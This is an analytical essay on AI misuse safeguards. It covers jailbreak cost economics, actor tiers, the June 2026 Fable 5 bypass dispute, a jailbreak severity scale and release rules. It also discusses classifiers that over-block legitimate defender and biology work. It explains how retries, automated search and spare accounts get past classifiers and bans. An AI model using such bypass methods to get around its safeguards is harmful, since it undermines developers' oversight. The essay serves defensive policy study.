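Safeguards probably make the most difference against actors in the middle of the table, such as criminal gangs and ordinary state operations. These actors could use the hosted model immediately if its safeguards were weak, and strong safeguards might delay them by several months. Safeguards probably matter less against amateurs, who may be unable to use the capability until someone turns it into a ready-made tool, and against top-priority state operations, which may not need the hosted model at all.

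Once the weights are public, the buffer ends for rich and poor attackers at almost the same time. AISI found that open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable. It occasionally refused a short task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

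In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 in a set-up meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. It produced working attacks on all six recent versions of the Firefox browser they tried, for about $1,000 each, the limit of RAND's OC1 budget. But they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building the test environment and preliminary experiments, and about the same on Chrome without success. An amateur could therefore afford to repeat such an attack but probably not to develop it.

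Simpler crimes need much less computing power. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated how much was needed to run disinformation, fraud and voice-cloning campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. Consumer hardware was enough for nearly all of them. The estimates measure whether the hardware could produce the material, not whether the material would deceive anyone.

It is less clear how much harm follows when the buffer ends. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that an open-weight release of Mythos in April would have accelerated cyber attacks without causing a disaster, since GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little visible change. An attacker who has an exploit still needs to reach victims and profit from access. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by this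 view but was less confident. A few months is a short time to judge by, especially since espionage may remain hidden for years.

Open-weight models also help defenders who were left out of the restricted release. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. A longer buffer makes these defenders wait longer for tools that could find their own vulnerabilities.

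In biology, the end of the buffer may affect attackers less equally. A novice who gets a capable model still has to do the laboratory work, while a state programme already has trained staff. Developers of open-weight models can also leave dangerous data out of training, so users have less to unlock. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked for protein models but that further training by users might undo it. Leaving the data out could therefore keep the capability from a novice who lacks the data and expertise to retrain a model, but a state programme would probably have both.

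## What did the June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show about judging a bypass?

In June 2026, the US government restricted a commercial AI model because of one reported jailbreak, although the government and the developer disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners. Within days, US officials heard that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

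On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

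On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

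### Conflicting accounts

The government cited national security to justify the controls. Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If so, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have used abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Each day of delay would have given attackers more time to find the same workaround.

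A senior administration official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic disputed the criticism. The source said that the first call included no details of the bypass, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sides spoke anonymously, and Amazon said it does not share details of such discussions with governments, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

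In its technical defence, Anthropic said on 12 June that it had seen the technique identify only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without a bypass. It later reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

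Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security professionals, repeats Anthropic's view that the bypass involved only routine defensive work. It appears to include Katie Moussouris among those who agreed. Moussouris built Microsoft's first bug bounty and had reviewed parts of the Amazon report.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results gave attackers little or no uplift, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. The researchers may have found only easy vulnerabilities because they pointed the model at code that contained easy ones. A test of the technique's limits would have to include vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique didn't expose the ability to find these, but the tests it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in the report. It also doesn't say what it told the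 weaker models, and a flaw is much easier to find when the tester already knows where to look.

A bypass should not have surprised anyone. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's account, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. The government therefore needed to know how much the Amazon technique unlocked, which was still in dispute in late June.

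### How the safety margin works

Much of the dispute turned on whether the technique had reached anything dangerous. Many cyber tasks are dual use, meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic therefore divides requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
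| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow |

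The blocked requests in the bottom two rows make up the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution.

The margin limits what a jailbreak can get past the classifier. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and harmful requests score 0.5 or more. Without a margin, the classifier blocks only requests that score 0.5 or more. An attacker who finds wording that lowers every score by 0.2 can then get answers to requests that would normally score below 0.7, including many harmful ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.3, the same wording works only for requests that would normally score below 0.5, all of which are harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak lowers the score much further for one kind of request, and a universal jailbreak does so for a whole class.

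The margin also makes repeated sampling more expensive. Suppose random changes in wording shift a request's score along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker's request normally scores 0.6. About one attempt in six gets through with the line at 0.5, but only about one in 740 with the line at 0.3. At the 0.6 cents per refusal worked out earlier, 740 attempts still cost less than $5, so stopping someone who can automate the attempts also requires account bans.

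Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. The exploit demonstration in the Amazon report does not fit that label well, because Anthropic categorizes exploit development as high-risk dual use. The demonstration may have been harmless in practice, since Haiku could write it too. If so, the bypass was minor because of what other models could already do, even though the classifiers should block that category of request.

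### What the fix achieved

The new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may provide some information in the remaining cases, but not enough to help an attacker.

The company doesn't say whether the failures are random. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and the refusals would cost less than $2 in total. If instead one kind of request in a hundred always gets through, retrying the others achieves nothing. The figure also covers only the technique as reported, which an attacker could modify.

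In exchange, the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The security benefit of the fix may have been small. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 had found the same vulnerabilities. Requests that Fable 5 blocks go to Opus 4.8, so a user may get much the same answer from the older model. The fix was more valuable if the technique would also have worked on harder targets, but Anthropic's published tests don't show whether it would have.

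### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic argued that the episode had been harder to resolve because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes:

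| Axis | Scores high if | Scores low if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches a cyber expert's work or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools can do the same, or only an expert could pick out the useful answers |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It takes a great deal of skilled prompting and many retries |
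| Discoverability | It is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain concerns skill in cyber security, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak can therefore be easy to use but unlock little, or the reverse.

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the grader ignores the other axes and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as when a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with others. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, the highest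 level, while a standard database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0, the lowest.

Anthropic's main worked example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging program used by a vast amount of other software. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and it had found the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A technique that worked only on this flaw would have scored zero for breadth, but a grader could still have raised the final level because the flaw was new, critical and in widely used software.

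If someone used the same jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the model would do exactly the same thing as in the previous case, but the capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even if the technique were public and worked on the first try.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the same rule would give the Amazon findings a CJS-0, because weaker models could already produce everything in the report. If the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities, as Fox Business reported, the capability gain would be near the maximum and the rating much higher. The two sides could have agreed on the scale and still reached very different ratings, because they disagreed about what the technique could do.

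Comparing a jailbreak with what other models can do correctly measures what an attacker gains from one more vulnerable model, but it has another drawback. If several developers each leave a weakness unfixed because attackers can get the same help from a competitor, attackers keep access to that help from all of their models. The developers could remove it only by acting together.

### When a program does the retrying

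Anthropic defines ease of weaponisation in terms of human effort and gives higher scores when the model does more of the work. By that definition, a jailbreak that needs hundreds of retries should score high if a script makes them, because running the script takes the attacker little effort. But the company's June outline lists many retries as a reason for a low score.

Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in 500 and each attempt costs 10 cents, the price used earlier to compare budgets. A success then costs $50 on average. The table shows the chance of at least one success, first with no bans and then when each attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban and a replacement account costs $100.

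| Attacker's budget | No bans | With bans |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 18% | 0% (cannot afford an account) |
| $1,000 (OC1) | over 99.9% | 30% |
| $10,000 (OC2) | over 99.9% | 98% |
| $1 million (OC3) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the developer doesn't ban accounts, the need for retries stops only attackers with very little money. Bans raise the average cost of a success to about $2,600, which also stops most amateurs. Anthropic therefore has some reason to treat a jailbreak that needs many retries as less severe, because retries expose the attacker to monitoring. If the developer's monitoring is poor, or the attacker has plenty of accounts, a low score for ease of weaponisation would be misleading.

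Automation affects the other axes too. A narrow jailbreak scores low for breadth, but an attacker who can find narrow jailbreaks cheaply can find a new one for each step of a plan. Forty at $50 each would cost $2,000, far less than the $14,000 minimum that FAR.AI gives for finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 with its toolkit. A secret technique scores low for discoverability, but secrecy offers little protection if an automated search can find an equivalent for a few hundred dollars.

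Anthropic deals with unreliable answers more carefully, lowering the score for capability gain if a technique produces many answers and the attacker needs expertise to choose between them. This is sensible for phishing emails, because a script cannot easily judge their quality. The score should not be lowered for exploits that a script can test by running them, and the draft's wording allows for this because it refers to the need for expertise.

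### Stating a budget and an actor tier

A severity rating would be more informative if it included how much an attacker would have to spend. Resilient Cyber draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was a model for Anthropic's scale. CVSS scores do not reflect whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw or can automate the exploitation at scale. The US cyber security agency CISA has stopped using them to set deadlines for federal repairs and adopted a method that gives more weight to context.

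The same article describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. The proof implies that a determined attacker can always find a jailbreak in principle, but it doesn't show what resources the search would take. Since perfect protection is impossible, those resources are the useful thing for a developer to measure.

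FAR.AI's leaderboard already reports costs in dollars, but a cost figure can mislead readers who forget how the testers obtained it. For example, the $14,000 minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol applies only to FAR.AI's method, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got the same model to assist with cyberattacks. A rating should therefore include the test method and date alongside its cost estimate, since a new classifier or a cheaper toolkit can quickly change the cost.

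Adding an actor tier to the rating would help because the same jailbreak gives different attackers different amounts of uplift. Anthropic gives its top capability-gain score only to jailbreaks that produce expert-level output or substantially help experts. A jailbreak that turns complete beginners into mediocre hackers would score lower, though it could do more total harm if there are enough beginners. The same jailbreak might give a state agency no uplift. A developer would know which attackers to worry about from a rating such as "high for OC2 and above, at about $2,600 per success", but not from CJS-3 alone.

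CNAS comes closer to this with its own four axes. Universality is similar to Anthropic's breadth, and "unlocks" covers how dangerous the content is and whether attackers could get it elsewhere. Depth distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that last through a conversation or a long agentic task. Diffusion measures how many people can use the jailbreak, from a single highly skilled team to anyone who can copy a published prompt. Diffusion is nearly an actor tier, but it leaves out money. A moderately skilled group with a large budget might use brute force to reproduce a jailbreak that a sophisticated team had found.

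There are good arguments for keeping the rating simple. A team that receives dozens of reports in a night needs to sort them quickly, and estimating the cost of an attack may take days of testing. Publishing that estimate could also show attackers which models are cheapest to break. Developers could address both concerns by issuing a provisional level at once, adding the budget and tier after testing, and withholding those details from the public until they have fixed the bypass.

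Industry work on the scale continued in November 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

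Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but point out that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to understate them, since a serious one damages their reputation. They want an independent expert to hear appeals, and developers to publish how often they overrule the expert. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in outside assessment, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in June when it judged the Amazon bypass minor.

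A stated price would make a developer's grading easier to check. If a developer says a jailbreak costs $2,600 per success and an outside tester repeatedly succeeds for $200 under the same conditions, the developer's figure is wrong. A tester would find it much harder to disprove a claim that a jailbreak needs "many retries".

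## How should release decisions be matched to actor tiers?

Developers rate jailbreaks after a model is released, but they have to consider attackers earlier, when they decide who may use the model and with what safeguards. The leading companies base this decision on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require extra safeguards. They often define a threshold by the kind of attacker the model would help, such as a novice or an expert, but rarely specify how much money that attacker has.

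### Attackers in the companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out the thresholds for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The table compares their main thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for cyber attacks.

| Threshold | Attacker | Money | What the company requires of itself |
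|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, bounties and security controls |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Millions of dollars | Equally strong protections for more kinds of request |
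| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | A novice with basic relevant training | Not stated | Safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI: Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Not stated | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI: High and Critical, cyber | Not stated | Not stated | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour |
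| Google: CBRN | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Not stated | A safety case and a security level slightly above RAND's SL2 |
| Google: cyber | Not stated | Not stated | The same |

Anthropic gives its figure of millions of dollars in a footnote. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist a team with that budget would otherwise have to recruit, and so help the team make a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for "moderately resourced state programs". The current wording describes the team's money and staff but not who employs it. This is more useful for testing, because a red team can imitate a budget more easily than a government.

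A developer can name an attacker in its policy without committing to stop that attacker. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers can reliably jailbreak a model, but its own plan only extends its existing protections to more kinds of request. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the previous policy presented some of these industry recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic's reason for the change is that a careful developer who pauses alone may let less careful ones set the pace. That argument is fair for pausing but weaker for jailbreaks, since a developer can strengthen its classifiers whatever its competitors do.

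OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what the model can do by itself. GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model in September 2026 because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, then released it widely on 3 September. The framework may soon change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

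Ranking attackers without considering their skill makes sense for a model that needs little guidance. Money then matters more, because it pays for the attempts to get past the safeguards and for the computing afterward.

### The missing budget

Suppose a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts and accounts cost $100 each. By the earlier ban calculation, a novice with $1,000 has a 16% chance of getting a harmful answer, and a novice with $30,000 has a chance of more than 99%. Both novices fit Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions equally well, so a developer could call the same safeguard adequate or useless depending on which novice it imagined.

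Google's wording leaves a similar gap. Google says its low to medium resourced actors are unlikely to be able to steal a model the way an OC3 group could. If that places them in OC1 and OC2, their budget is at most $10,000 by RAND's figures. That is only the bottom of the budget range Righetti gives for a lone non-expert planning a biological attack.

Google uses the same point to justify its security level for CBRN, arguing that the people who would gain most from the model could not steal it. But a criminal gang could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and novices could then use the model without safeguards. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, and it designed its additions to SL2 to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The level may therefore be adequate even though the argument for it is incomplete.

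OpenAI comes closest to specifying a budget in its list of possible safeguard tests. It suggests measuring red-teamers' "success per resources", both in breaking the model and in creating accounts without detection, as well as the time taken to patch a jailbreak. These are the right quantities, but OpenAI does not say what resources the testers should have or how much success is too much.

### Four release choices

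A developer can publish a model's weights, offer the model to everyone with safeguards, offer it only to vetted users, or keep it in-house. Each choice restrains different attackers, assuming they cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere.

| Release choice | Attackers it restrains | Attackers it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | People who cannot run the model or act on its advice | Everyone else |
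| General access with safeguards | OC1, and much of OC2 if bans work | Gangs with many accounts, and states |
| Trusted access | OC1, OC2 and much of OC3 | Insiders, thieves of trusted accounts, and states |
| No release | Nearly everyone outside the company | The company's own insiders, and states that can steal the weights |

Since open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about half a year in cyber capability, the last three choices mostly buy time there.

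The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing was an example of trusted access. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The case for restricting it therefore rested more on its ability to exploit flaws than on its ability to find them.

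The June split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 combined general access with trusted access. The public can use the model for ordinary work, but anyone with an account can also try to reach its dangerous abilities. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partners, an attacker first had to compromise a partner. The split helps a gang that can afford thousands of accounts much more than it helps amateurs, who would probably fail either way.

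OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic release some models first to selected partners. These temporary limits hold back attackers in most tiers while they last. Their value depends on whether the developer and its partners use the time to test safeguards and fix vulnerable software.

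OpenAI staged access to Astra by capability. The public got the model with safeguards, while only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cyber work. A programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend that access to more defenders. OpenAI's published exploit tests used the Daybreak Blue configuration, and with it Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during an evaluation. Those tests measure what a trusted user could do, so a separate test of the public version is needed to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get the same help.

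Google also considers the scale of a release, and treats small private deployments as potentially much less risky than public ones. A small release does reduce the number of likely attackers, but those who remain may be more capable than average, because a state has good reason to target the few organisations with access to a restricted model. Google may also publish weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it sets no numerical test for that judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

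### The August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with harmless questions, but thought waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

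To update the classifier, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. They consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and it gives health workers more support with clinical tasks.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, including those from professional researchers, still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for drug development. Drug research is hard to separate from weapons work. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

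The 85% figure measures how much the change helps users, not how it affects security. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but gives no attack success rates from before and after the change. The narrower safety margin could let repeated sampling succeed with fewer attempts, while a more accurate classifier could increase the number needed. Testing both versions at the same attack budget would show which effect was larger.

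The decision to block research but allow health questions can still be sound, as a simple comparison shows. Answering a class of requests does more good than harm if

(1 − π) × v > π × u × D

Here *π* is the share of requests that come from attackers, *v* is an answer's value to a legitimate user, *u* is how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. For a question about symptoms, *u* is close to zero, so the system should answer.

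Suppose an answer to an advanced virology question is worth $10 to a researcher, one request in a million comes from an attacker, each answer raises that attacker's chance of success by one in 10,000, and a successful attack would cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 per answer, so the developer should block the request. If vetting reduces the attackers' share of requests to one in 100 million, the expected harm falls to $1 and the developer should allow the request.

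These invented figures also show how vetting can fail. The attackers who pass it may be trained scientists with a laboratory. If an answer helps them a hundred times as much as it helps the average attacker, the expected harm is $100 again. Vetting is worthwhile only if it reduces the share of attackers by a larger factor than it raises their average ability. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring users who have passed vetting.

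Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

The company also justifies its caution by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Blocking ordinary accounts is a weak defence against these states, since a state could apply for trusted access through a genuine research institute. Blocking them hinders a state mainly if the model can do something that the state's own staff and other available models cannot.

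### A rule for matching release to tier

The harm formula from the budget comparison can be turned into a release rule. The developer first lists the tiers that the model would give serious uplift, compared with the best alternative they already have. For each tier it sets a budget and a limit on the chance of getting past the safeguards within that budget:

t = A / (n × q × c)

*A* is the number of successful attacks per year the developer will tolerate, *n* × *q* is the number of attackers in the tier who try each year, and *c* is the chance that an attacker who gets past the safeguards completes the attack. The developer then chooses the widest release that keeps every listed tier within its limit *t*.

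Suppose the developer tolerates one successful attack per century from each tier, so that *A* is 0.01. If 100 novices try each year and 1% of those who get the model's help succeed, the limit for novices is 1%. If one criminal gang tries each year and would succeed 10% of the time with that help, the limit for gangs is 10%. If one state operation tries each year and would succeed 50% of the time with that help, the limit for states is 2%.

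The table compares attacks through ordinary and verified accounts on a safeguard that fails nine times in a million attempts, the rate at which paid testers broke two versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The assumed cost is 10 cents per attempt, with a 5% risk of a ban each time. Ordinary accounts cost $100 each. For a verified account, an attacker must buy a false identity, at an invented price of $5,000.

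| Attacker | Ordinary accounts | Verified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with $1,000 (OC1) | 0.2% | Under 0.1%, using their own identity |
| Novice with $30,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Gang with $1 million (OC3) | 83% | 3.5% |
| State operation with $10 million (OC4) | Over 99.9% | 30% |

With ordinary accounts, the richer novice exceeds the 1% limit. Identity checks bring both the novice and the gang within their limits without any change to the classifier. The developer could instead keep ordinary accounts and reduce the failure rate to about 1.7 per million, but that would be enough only for the novice. The state operation exceeds its limit in both columns, and a real state could probably obtain false identities for much less than $5,000. If the model would give the state serious uplift, the developer should restrict it to a few closely watched organisations or keep it in-house. If the state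 already has something as good as the model, its attempts are no reason to restrict access.

The next table applies the rule more generally. Each row adds measures for one tier of actor to those in the rows above. A developer needs the added measures only if the model gives that tier serious uplift.

| Tier | Block | Watch | Identity | Weight security and government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
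| OC1 | Clearly harmful requests, with a safety margin | Repeated refusals on one account | A phone number or payment card | SL1 |
| OC2 | Dual-use requests that would give a lone attacker serious uplift | Linked accounts and jailbreaks for sale | Official documents for dual-use work | SL2 |
| OC3 and insiders | Automation of whole attacks, except for vetted users | Patterns across many accounts, and vetted users | Proof of employer and purpose | SL3, with reports to the police |
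| OC4 | Abilities that no other available model offers, except for named organisations | Signs of state campaigns | Checks on whole organisations, with government help | SL4, with government testing before release |
| OC5 | All outside use, if the model would give decisive help | The developer's own staff and networks | Little value | SL5, with protection from intelligence services |

For the strongest attackers, the table shifts from safeguards on the model to security around it, because these attackers can avoid the product. The companies' plans do not always follow the tiers this closely. For a future model that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against users backed by "top-tier states". But it expects this to mean security roughly at SL4, one level below RAND's standard for top-priority state operations. It also says the requirement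 should depend on the strongest plausible attacker who has not joined a credible safety regime, so the required level could be higher.

### Do tiers still mean anything if AI supplies the skill?

A novice with a good model may soon perform like a professional, so tiers based on skill could go out of date with every new model. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, apparent skill was also only weakly related to the rest of an account's risk score.

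The rule can account for much of this change because it treats money and skill separately. When a model makes novices more competent, *c* rises and the limit *t* becomes stricter. In the example above, if novices' chance of completing an attack rose from 1% to 10%, their limit would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and even verified accounts would only just meet it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons already covers a change of this kind, since a model reaches it by replacing a scarce specialist on a team.

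Attackers can also use one model to break another, which is a harder problem. Suppose a new open-weight model automates the search for jailbreaks well enough to raise a guarded model's failure rate from 9 to 90 per million. The novice with $30,000 and ordinary accounts would then have a 41% chance of success, up from 5%, although neither the guarded model nor the novice had changed. Developers therefore have to retest released models as other companies' models improve.

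### Who passes the vetting?

Trusted access tends to favour large institutions, which have compliance staff, known names and existing contracts. OpenAI lists "trusted customer relationships" among the ways to establish that a user is trustworthy. A security consultant working alone, a small university laboratory in a poor country or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no such relationships, even though attackers exploit flaws in the volunteer's software too.

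An organization's size is also a doubtful sign of safety. If one employee in 100,000 would misuse the model, a company that gives 50,000 employees access has a 39% chance of including at least one such person, compared with 0.01% for a laboratory with ten staff. Large companies may watch their employees more closely, but the developer should check that they do.

This objection is a reason to change vetting rather than drop it, because without vetting attackers would get the same access. A developer could verify individuals as well as organisations, let established researchers vouch for small teams, decide applications by a deadline and hear appeals. It could also publish acceptance rates by country and organisation size, which would show whether small applicants were rejected more often. Each new route to access could also be used by attackers, so newly vetted users could start with low limits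 and closer monitoring.

### The burden on defenders

Strict safeguards can hinder honest security work more than they hinder crime. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities.

Defenders are vulnerable to false alarms because they use models openly and in volume. If a classifier wrongly stops 0.5% of steps, a defensive task of 200 steps has a 63% chance of at least one interruption. Astra's separate monitor for unauthorised actions can also stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. A defender who rewords a blocked request and tries again looks much like an attacker using repeated sampling. A ban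 can do more harm to a hospital's security team, which may depend on a single account, than to an attacker who expects bans and has spare accounts.

The objection is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already provide. A capable attacker can switch models, so the safeguard mostly inconveniences people who use an approved commercial service. Developers could relax their safeguards on those abilities as alternatives spread. OpenAI's framework allows this if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but two developers who each stay slightly stricter than an unsafe competitor could still end up with weak safeguards.

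When only the newest models have an ability, loosening general access would also help attackers, so faster trusted access is the better answer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. A small security team loses part of that window every week it waits for approval. OpenAI also points to insecure software and underfunded maintenance, which access to a better model will not fix by itself.

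### What a release test should report

OpenAI reported a 91.5% refusal rate for Astra in cyber jailbreak tests but did not give the number of attempts or the budget. As with the fix to Fable 5, how well the model withstands repeated attempts largely depends on whether its failures to refuse are random. If they are, an attacker who tries ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

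Anthropic's standard for biology has a related weakness. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, but if attacks become cheaper, equally robust classifiers will stop fewer attackers.

A more useful release test would report results in terms of what attackers spend. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Success at tested budgets, per request | 0.5% at $1,000, 4% at $10,000, 15% at $100,000 |
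| Extrapolation | 40% at $1 million, with a plausible range of 20% to 70% |
| Accounts | About 980 per request at the highest budget, at $100 each |
| Expert labour | 60 hours to adapt the attack software |
| Validity | Tested in December 2026, with a new test due by June 2027 |

The developer should test a safeguard at several attack budgets, because one that is adequate against OC1 actors may be useless against OC3 actors. It should give any extrapolation as a range, because forecasts become unreliable far beyond the number of attempts tested. It should list accounts and expert hours separately, because a gang may have plenty of accounts but nobody who can adapt the software, while a lone expert may have the skill but few accounts. The developer should also test the version it plans to sell, with bans switched on in at least part of the test.

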